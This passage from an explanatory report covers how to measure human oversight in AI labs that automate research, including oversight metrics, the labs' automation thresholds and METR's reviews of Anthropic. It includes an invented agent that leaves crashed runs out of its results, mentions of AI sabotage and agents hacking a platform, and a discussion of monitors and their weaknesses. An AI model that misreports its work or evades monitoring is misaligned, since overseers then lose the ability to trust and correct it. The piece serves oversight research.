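| Review load divided by capacity | Above 1 for two weeks | Limit new changes to 250 hours of review a week |
| Planted faults caught | 7 or fewer out of 20 in a quarter | Make fewer high-risk changes and test reviewers again within a month |
| Failures in one week | 56 or more from 750 changes | Stop agents' releases that day, except repairs |
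| Running total of failures above 41 a week | 25 | Halve agents' changes if nobody finds the cause within a week |
| Error budget | 43.2 minutes used in 30 days | Release only repairs |
| Changes merged by agents in one hour | 100 | Halt all agents automatically |
| Time to halt all agents in a drill | More than 10 minutes | Allow no unattended agents until a repeat drill succeeds |

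## Measuring oversight in a lab that automates its own research

An AI lab changes its software as any other firm does, but it also changes how it trains and tests its models. Suppose a lab has to choose between two sets of training data, A and B, for its next large model. An AI agent runs 20 small experiments with each set, writes up the results and recommends B. The head of research reads the write-up and approves. But eight of the runs with B went so badly that they crashed, and the agent left them out of B's average. The lab then spends three months training the model on the worse data.

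No service goes down and no customer complains, so the lab's change failure rate and incident count stay the same. To notice the problem, the lab would have to measure how well people oversee the research itself.

### Oversight needed, available and achieved

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI labs. The table groups them by whether they help measure the oversight a lab needs, has available, or achieves. The oversight gap is the oversight needed minus the oversight achieved.

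| Metric | What the lab records | What it reveals about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI scores on AI research tasks | Nothing directly |
| 2 | Scores of AI alone, people alone, and both together | Needed |
| 3 | Share of staged sabotage attempts that its safeguards catch | Available |
| 4 | Test results for deception, sabotage and similar behavior | Needed |
| 5 | Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Nothing directly |
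| 6 | Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps | Available |
| 7 | Role of AI in high-stakes decisions | Needed, achieved |
| 8 | How researchers spend their time | Achieved |
| 9 | Defects in AI output, by level of review | Needed, achieved |
| 10 | Attempts by AI systems to subvert real work | Needed |
| 11 | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Available, achieved |
| 12 | How the lab divides its computing power | Nothing directly |
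| 13 | Computing's share of research spending | Nothing directly |
| 14 | What AI systems may do, and with what human approval | Needed |

The four metrics that reveal nothing directly about oversight track how much research AI does or how fast AI is improving.

Only three metrics concern the oversight available, and only metric 3 tests it. The number of researchers is a crude measure, because it can rise while fewer of them understand the work. A lab can survey staff on how much AI helps with checking, but people's estimates of AI's benefits are unreliable. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median increases in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, and METR gave reasons to doubt even those lower figures.

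Labs may still come to depend on such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that in February 2026 Anthropic judged its models' research abilities mainly by surveying 16 staff, because the models had already maxed out most of the relevant tests.

Chan and colleagues rate each of the five metrics discussed below for how feasible it is to collect and how sensitive the results would be.

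| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 7. AI in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| 8. Researchers' time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 9. Defects by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 10. Subversion attempts | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 14. Permission lists | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

They recommend that labs interested in oversight start with metrics 7, 8 and 14. They expect metric 9 to take the most effort, which is unfortunate because it is the only one of the 14 they describe as tracking the oversight gap directly.

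### Decisions and permissions

Metric 7 is a short questionnaire that a lab could attach to the sign-off for any major decision, such as launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. In the invented lab, the head of research would record that AI had analyzed the experiments, drafted the memo and made a recommendation that she adopted without significant changes. She would also rate how crucial the AI's role was and describe how she had overseen the AI.

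If she honestly answered "I read the summary", the lab would have a warning before the three-month run began. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, so the lab could check a few answers against its records of which files she opened. It would also need to define high-stakes decisions in advance, which is hard because a minor choice about how to score a test can later affect a release.

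Metric 14, the permission list, covers a lab's policy rather than its practice. It lists which kinds of action an AI system may take alone and which need a person's approval. A lab has to make these decisions anyway, so writing them down is fairly easy.

Even an accurate list can give false comfort. Suppose the invented lab requires approval for any training run above 1,000 chip-hours (one chip-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). An agent could launch 20 runs of 900 chip-hours each, using 18,000 in total, without needing approval. Human approval can also be perfunctory, as it was for the choice of training data. The lab should therefore compare the list with its logs, and count the exceptions that people granted and the approvals that took only seconds.

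Wider permissions aren't always a bad sign. If an AI system makes far fewer mistakes than people at a task, the lab may need less oversight of that task even though the system acts alone.

### Review time and the defects that get through

For metric 8, software would record what researchers do on their screens and sort it into categories, such as designing experiments, directing AI tools and reviewing AI output. The lab would then track the share of time spent on each. Staff may object to the surveillance, and the software can't measure how hard someone is thinking.

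The share of time spent on review can also mislead if the lab ignores the volume of work. Suppose a researcher used to spend 10% of a 40-hour week reviewing 10 pieces of AI output, or 24 minutes each. Now she spends 20% of her week reviewing 40 pieces, so each gets only 12 minutes even though her review time has doubled.

Metric 9 measures how well the reviewing works. The lab randomly samples AI output, including code, analyses of experiments and notes on training runs. For each item, it records what kind of human review took place, how much AI helped with that review, what defects people found, when they found them and how serious the defects were.

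A lab that relies on everyday records for this comparison will get it backwards, because careful reviewers find more defects. The table shows 100 AI-written analyses that reviewers checked quickly and 100 that they reviewed in detail, each with at most one defect.

| | Quick look | Detailed review |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found in review | 2 | 8 |
| Further defects found in a later full audit | 10 | 4 |
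| All defects | 12 | 12 |

Before the audit, the analyses that got a detailed review look four times as bad as those that got a quick look. The audit shows that both groups were equally good before review, and that the quick look let through more than twice as many defects. So the lab has to audit a sample from each group to the same standard.

Defects are also harder to define in research. Engineers will usually agree that charging a customer twice is a fault, but competent researchers may disagree about whether an agent should have left out a crashed run. The answer may become clear only long after publication.

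### Attempts to subvert the work

Metric 10 counts attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments, insert back doors or manipulate test results in real work, whether or not they succeed. For each attempt, the lab records what the system tried to do, how people detected it, how much damage the attempt could have done, and whether it seemed deliberate. Intent can be hard to judge. An agent that deletes failed runs may be hiding them or may have misread a request to tidy up, and its written reasoning may be a misleading justification.

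The count is also hard to interpret without metric 3, the share of staged sabotage attempts that the lab's safeguards catch. To measure this, the lab tells an AI system to attempt sabotage in an isolated copy of its research environment. Suppose the safeguards catch 60% of staged attempts in one quarter, and the lab detects 12 real ones. That suggests about 20 real attempts. If the safeguards catch only 30% the next quarter and the lab detects 6 real attempts, the estimate is still 20, and the count has halved because monitoring got worse.

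As with planted faults in code, this estimate assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones. Real attempts may well be harder to catch, because an AI system told to sabotage something may behave differently from one that does so unprompted, and an isolated copy never exactly matches the original. The estimate is still better than the count alone. Such tests are now under way, and METR has published red-teaming exercises, or staged attacks, on the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents.

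In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the people overseeing the agents missed some of their activity at the time.

### Reading the metrics together

Chan and colleagues single out a rise in both AI involvement in high-stakes decisions (metric 7) and defects in AI output (metric 9) as especially worrying, because the two increases multiply. Suppose the invented lab makes 100 high-stakes decisions a year.

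| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that rest on an AI analysis | 20 | 60 |
| Share of AI analyses with an undetected serious defect | 5% | 10% |
| Decisions that rest on a defective analysis | 1 | 6 |

The lab would have made 3 such decisions if only AI involvement had risen, and 2 if only the defect rate had risen. It would still have made 1 if AI involvement had tripled while the defect rate fell to a third of its old level, so a rise in metric 7 is not alarming by itself. The calculation assumes that analyses behind major decisions are defective as often as other analyses, although people may check them more carefully.

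The combination also helps with timing, because a lab can know on the day it makes a decision that AI shaped it, but defects may take months to emerge. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, and that there may be less time to act by the time they look bad.

Gradual trends can also hide a sudden change. Suppose AI does 95% of a lab's research tasks, but progress still depends on people choosing which questions to pursue. If AI takes over that choice too, its share of tasks rises by only a few points. But research could become much faster, and the lab would have removed a point at which people had to stop and think about what the lab was doing.

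### What Anthropic has published

No lab has published all of these metrics, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives some related figures. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out by how much. In his simplest model, only coding gets faster, and

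*growth in research output = (growth in code) ^ (share of time once spent coding)*

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, writing eight times as much code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. But AI-written code may be wordier. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though with a wide margin of error. If that applies at Anthropic, the increase in code after adjusting for wordiness is about 4.4 times, and the same formula gives 2.1 times the research output. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 times.

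The discount is less reassuring for oversight, because a reviewer still has to read wordy code even if it adds little to research. If Anthropic's reviewers read every line, their load per engineer has grown about eightfold, although some lines need only a glance. If they check only the research results, and each result takes as long to check as before, their load has grown about two and a half times. Their working hours can't have grown nearly as much.

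Anthropic calls human code review a new bottleneck. This is partly good news, because it suggests that changes still wait for a person to check them. But Anthropic doesn't report how long changes wait or how many faults its human reviewers catch, so outsiders can't tell how much the pressure to keep up has shortened reviews.

Anthropic also tested its automated Claude reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. That is a useful improvement, because those bugs had passed every check in place at the time. But if the number of bugs escaping those checks grew in proportion to the code, eight times as much code would still leave more than five times as many bugs after the reviewer caught a third of them.

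The test may also overstate the reviewer's ability. Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes by its engineers, and a Claude reviewer may be worse at spotting mistakes that Claude made. The bugs also all caused incidents on a public service, so the test provides little evidence about faults that cause no incident, such as the missing runs.

### Why staff correct Claude less often

Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, even on the hardest tasks. It presents this as evidence that Claude's code works. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

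To measure success, Anthropic has another copy of Claude judge each session. A session counts as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. If an engineer stops checking Claude's work closely, she makes fewer corrections, so the success rate can rise even if Claude is no better.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, offers a third way to read such a figure. It lists the frequency of human review or intervention as a possible sign of how much AI research has been automated. A lab should record reviews and interventions separately, because a review that leads to no correction at least shows that somebody looked.

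Claude has clearly improved. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Staff attention can't affect these results, so better work by Claude probably explains at least part of the fall in corrections.

There are also hints that people are paying less attention to their work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and said, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." That is only one person's account, but researchers' attention would still be valuable. Anthropic took 127 moments when a researcher had made a strong choice and asked Claude models to suggest a next step from the same point. A Claude judge preferred the models' suggestions to the researcher's choice only about 20% of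 the time. In 129 other moments, chosen because the researcher had gone off course, it preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. Someone who always accepted Claude's suggestion would avoid some mistakes but also lose many good decisions.

Better work and weaker attention can produce exactly the same fall in corrections, as this invented example shows.

| In 1,000 sessions | A year ago | Now, if the work is better | Now, if attention is weaker |
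|---|---|---|---|
| Claude makes a serious mistake | 200 | 80 | 200 |
| Staff correct it | 150 | 60 | 60 |
| Staff miss it | 50 | 20 | 140 |
| Sessions with a correction | 15% | 6% | 6% |
| Uncorrected sessions that contain a mistake | 6% | 2% | 15% |

The lab should measure the last row, which it could do by applying metric 9 to uncorrected sessions. Experts who took no part in the sessions would thoroughly check the work from 100 of them, picked at random. They would expect to find about 2 mistakes if the work is better and about 15 if attention is weaker. Planting faults would also separate the two explanations, because staff catch 75% of mistakes in the first case and 30% in the second.

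Anthropic has published no such audit. Toner and colleagues note that public information about AI R&D automation depends almost entirely on voluntary releases, and that companies may choose what to share partly to attract investment. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the trend in corrections, but outsiders cannot tell which column it belongs in.

### Where the comparison with software firms breaks down

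Many of the measures that work for a software firm also work for a lab. A lab can compare its review load with its capacity, plant faults to test its reviewers, and practice halting its agents. Measures that depend on failures coming to light transfer much less well.

A software firm learns of many faults without looking for them, because customers complain and monitoring tools raise alarms. But a wrong research result can sit in a report unnoticed for years. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work. Somebody had to try the method at full scale to discover that the result did not carry over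 cleanly to the large models Anthropic deploys, because no alarm could have revealed it.

Faults in tests are worse, because they spread into later decisions. Suppose the invented lab tests whether its models can carry out cyberattacks, and a bug makes them look safer than they are by scoring every attempt that runs out of time as a failure. If the lab runs the test twice a week and finds the bug after 12 weeks, it has to recheck 24 results and every decision that relied on them. Fixing the test takes a minute but does nothing about a model the lab has already released. Toner and colleagues say labs now use AI models as judges on a massive scale to filter training data, grade answers and train models to be safe. A fault in one of these judges could therefore affect many models at once.

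If a lab records which tests each major decision relied on, it can limit the damage from a faulty test and count how many decisions it has to reopen. A software firm's failure rate doesn't include an equivalent count.

Some research decisions can't be undone. If a lab publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. It can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but by then the model may have helped to train its successor. At the CSET workshop, a lab employee described using internal AI tools to create about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. If some of those rewarded cheating, the lab would have to find every model that had trained on them, and might have to train those models again. A rollback drill should therefore include tracing which models trained on a faulty dataset.

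When a lab, like a software firm, works faster, it builds more on an error before anyone finds it. METR estimates that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

Finally, a research agent might hide a fault, whereas the shop's double charge was not hidden. Software teams can usually assume that escaped defects are accidents and that similar ones will recur at a roughly steady rate. If an agent is choosing when to cause harm, a long period without incidents is much weaker evidence of safety.

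### What agents' logs make possible

Agents are easier to oversee than people in one respect, because their work is logged. A human researcher who drops eight awkward results may leave no trace of them, but an agent's logs would show that it started 40 runs when its write-up averaged only 32. A simple automatic check could compare the two numbers and hold up the decision until someone explained the difference. The lab could also rerun the analysis with the crashed runs included, which takes far less effort than having a colleague reconstruct months of work.

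This works only if the logs are complete, agents can't edit them, and someone acts on what the logs show. Chan and colleagues say that records such as written reasoning and the model's internal activity could make AI work easier to audit than human work. But a lab that produces millions of pages of these records will need AI to read most of them. People then have to check the AI reader, perhaps by planting a few suspicious entries and counting how many it reports.

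Logs can also show how closely people attend to an AI's output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. They did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise, which suggests they directed their attention sensibly.

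A lab could easily track the same figure for its own researchers without recording their screens. A fall would be worth investigating, but it would be ambiguous in the same way as Anthropic's falling corrections, because someone who sends no follow-up may have trusted the answer blindly or spent an hour checking it by hand. The study did not measure whether the answers were right, and all three of its authors are affiliated with OpenAI.

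### Untested ideas and unchecked results

Some scientists in other fields are already producing ideas faster than they can test them. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection.

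Checking AI's output uses up some of the time AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of people who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of it on checking. For someone who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three-quarters.

The survey is better evidence that the bottleneck is moving than of how fast it is moving. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users. Most of the scientists surveyed did not report a growing backlog. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study did not assess the quality of the waiting hypotheses, so some of the backlog may be ideas that nobody needs to test.

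AI labs should be able to test ideas faster than biologists can, because most of their experiments run on computers. But they still have to pay for computing power, and people still have to judge the results. Anthropic reports that it has more new ideas, tools and projects than it can pursue.

As with a growing review queue, a backlog of untested ideas is less worrying than having no backlog only because nobody is checking. Suppose the invented lab's agents produce 100 research results a month and its staff can independently reproduce 20. If the lab relies only on reproduced results, the backlog grows by 80 a month. If it relies on all 100, it has no backlog, but 80% of the results it builds on are unconfirmed.

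The length of the backlog would therefore mislead the lab. A better measure is the share of results in use that someone independent has reproduced, starting with those behind high-stakes decisions. In the invented lab, a second researcher who repeated the comparison of A and B would have had to decide what to do about the eight crashed runs.

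## Early warning thresholds for AI labs and who checks them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published levels of research automation at which they plan to strengthen their safeguards. These thresholds work much like the alarm levels a software firm might set for its failure rate, but they are harder to measure, and each lab largely decides for itself whether it has crossed one.

### What the labs measure

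Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The table uses the versions from July 2026 (Anthropic), April 2025 (OpenAI) and September 2025 (Google DeepMind).

| Lab | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Security projects, full logging of AI development, alignment tests, outside review |
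| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI outperforms human research scientists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | Stronger protection against theft of its models |
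| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Stronger protection still |

OpenAI labels the first half of its "Critical" definition a leading indicator and the second half, a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months, a lagging one. A lab may have trained several new models by the time it meets the second half.

Anthropic defines a doubling of the rate of progress as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, a year would bring the equivalent of an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase. The baseline must be the fastest progress Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

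Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic promises to delay development until its safeguards are good enough only if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its serious competitors can already show that they have contained the risk. Otherwise it plans to continue development while it improves its safeguards. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

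### Why the thresholds can miss failing oversight

These thresholds mostly track what AI can do or how fast it is improving. The responses include better logging and monitoring, but no lab in the table bases a research automation threshold on whether people still check the research properly.

Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that its threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only made up for a slowdown in AI progress. For example, if a shortage of good ideas would have halved the rate of progress but AI tools doubled it again, the overall rate would be unchanged. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect AI repeatedly speeding up its own development. But AI would be doing much of the research by then, and people might understand very little of it.

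Another threshold in the policy comes closer to measuring oversight. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. A lab could cross it by giving an existing model more access, without improving the model. But the threshold still measures the opportunity for harm, not how well people would notice the harm.

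A lab can also recognize a danger, adopt a safeguard, and then fail to notice that the safeguard is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026. Finding the gap required checking that the filters were running, which better tests of the models' knowledge of biology would not have done.

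A threshold for oversight could be simple. For example, a lab could stop running research agents unattended if its safeguards caught fewer than half of the staged sabotage attempts in a calendar quarter.

### How much research a doubling represents

A threshold set at double the rate of progress may also give warning too late for the people who review the research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why researchers' work has to speed up much more than overall progress does. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its assessment of Anthropic.

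In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency contribute equally to progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress has to come from efficiency, which must improve 27-fold in a year instead of threefold. That is three years of efficiency gains in one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and computing power for experiments matter equally,

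*rate of efficiency gains = √(research labor × computing power for experiments)*

To triple the rate with the same computing power, the lab needs nine times the labor.

| Research labor | Rate of efficiency gains | Overall rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |

In the middle row, the lab does three times as much research work as before but is still well below Anthropic's threshold. If each piece still needs as much checking, the lab needs three times as many hours of review, as the invented software firm did when its changes tripled.

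Cotra puts the range at four to nine times the labor, then raises it to roughly ten because discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. She calls this estimate very uncertain. Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code, described earlier, was only about 2.5 times the research output, though it covered an earlier period. On either estimate, the amount of work to check can grow a lot before progress doubles.

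### From a staff survey to a crossed threshold

Anthropic's public position on its threshold changed several times in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic judges the risk from automated research very low, mainly from a survey of 16 staff |
| 8 July | Anthropic revises the definition of the threshold |
| 14 August | Anthropic reports that AI has sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
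| Early November | Anthropic tells investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review and its own estimate of the acceleration |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors it has met the threshold |

In its original review, METR sharply criticized the February survey for its small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions and the coarse choice of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone.

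Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the models the company had on 15 July. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite than the public one. The private version's central estimate was a factor just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

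METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. These judgments are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

Anthropic based its 10 November announcement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress," according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The policy allows Anthropic to act on expected as well as observed progress, which is sensible for an early warning.

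But the two statements leave it unclear when an outside review is required. The policy requires one when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic could announce that the company has crossed the threshold even though no model has. A clearer rule would require the review whether it is the company or a model that has crossed it.

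Nearly four months passed between the date the August report covered and the announcement. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made almost eight months of normal progress in that time.

### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR did not try Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

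The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number for each model. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

*acceleration = points gained per year after October 2025 / points gained per year before*

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

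The assumed start date of the faster trend can matter even more. *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* gives two estimates that Anthropic made earlier in 2026 from the same index.

| Faster trend begins with | Points per year before | Points per year after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The second estimate depends heavily on one large jump, between Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos Preview two months later. Including newer, unreleased models makes a lasting change look more likely than a single jump and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders who see only released models would therefore get a lower figure.

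When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the scores understated Anthropic's earlier progress. Suppose Anthropic appeared to gain 15 points a year before and 28.5 after, a ratio of 1.9. If it had really gained 20 points a year before, the ratio would be about 1.4. METR's other explanation is that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. In August, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) noted that the research group Epoch AI's own index showed no recent speed-up.

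METR's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR compared recent progress with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic. The policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. A faster baseline would give a lower ratio, so a ratio of 1.9 on METR's measure may correspond to a lower one on Anthropic's.

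METR's overall judgment also drew on other evidence, most of it unpublished. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. A speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Choosing a research question is not a well-specified task, and METR considers the link between progress on well-specified tasks and broader abilities uncertain.

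### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI. If progress was 1.9 times as fast, AI accounted for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and other causes alone would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast. This assumes that the contributions can be added together, although new staff and better AI probably increase each other's effects.

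METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said that AI let people try many experiments they would once have skipped, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

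In informal polls using emoji reactions, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The figure is close to Cotra's estimate of ten, but both could easily be wrong.

Under the policy, it only has to be "plausible" that the doubling is substantially due to automation. METR's 80% would meet that test even if the true share were much lower. It was harder to determine whether progress had doubled at all.

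### An uncertain number near a fixed threshold

If we take METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 at face value, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true acceleration was 2 or more. With that much uncertainty, whether the threshold counts as crossed depends on how sure the lab has to be before declaring it crossed, not on whether the best estimate is 1.9 or 2.1. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify a confidence level.

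| Rule for declaring a doubling | Best estimate needed |
|---|---|
| The interval includes 2 | About 1.4 |
| The best estimate is at least 2 | 2.0 |
| The whole interval is above 2 | About 2.5 |

These figures assume that the interval's width stays proportional to the estimate. An estimate of 1.9 is well past the threshold under the first rule, but the last rule would let Anthropic wait until it was improving its models two and a half times as fast.

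The right rule depends on the response the threshold triggers. Better logging and an outside review are useful even after a false alarm, so a lab should start them under the first rule. Halting all development is much more disruptive, so a lab could reasonably require stronger evidence first. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder responses might be sensible. If the first response had been set at 1.4, the argument over "just below two" would have mattered much less.

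Like a baseline, a threshold should stay fixed. Anthropic revised this one in April and July 2026, the second time a week before the date covered by its August report. It published its reasons and called the threshold difficult to define. There is no evidence that it made the change to avoid crossing it. Still, a lab that revises a definition should report its results under both the old and new versions for a while.

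### What outside reviewers could check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe.

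This is a serious limitation, because readers can argue about the 1.9 but can't check the evidence that mattered more to METR. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dealt more directly with oversight. It examined whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic had raised its own estimate of this risk from very low to low. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's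 safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If a model's limited ability is what keeps the risk low, the lab needs to know that its monitoring works before the model becomes more capable, which can happen within months. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

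The staged attacks mentioned earlier test monitoring more directly. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system and found weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

Some critics doubt that METR can hold a lab to account. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to lab employees, and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses those ties, and also that one member of the acceleration team declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from labs for its work,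 though the labs give it free use of their models.

METR has been willing to publish unwelcome findings, which counts against the idea that it simply approves what labs tell it. But Gyges is right that its authority is limited. METR can criticize a lab, but it can't compel one to hand over a document or stop a training run.

### Tests that run out and a proposed replacement

The shortage of hard enough tests, which led Anthropic to rely on its staff survey, is getting worse. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, METR reported that public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. That task length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, a test built around week-long tasks would become too easy within months, and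 each harder replacement takes people longer to write and check.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Their suggested yardstick, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

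*perplexity = 1 / (typical probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next)*

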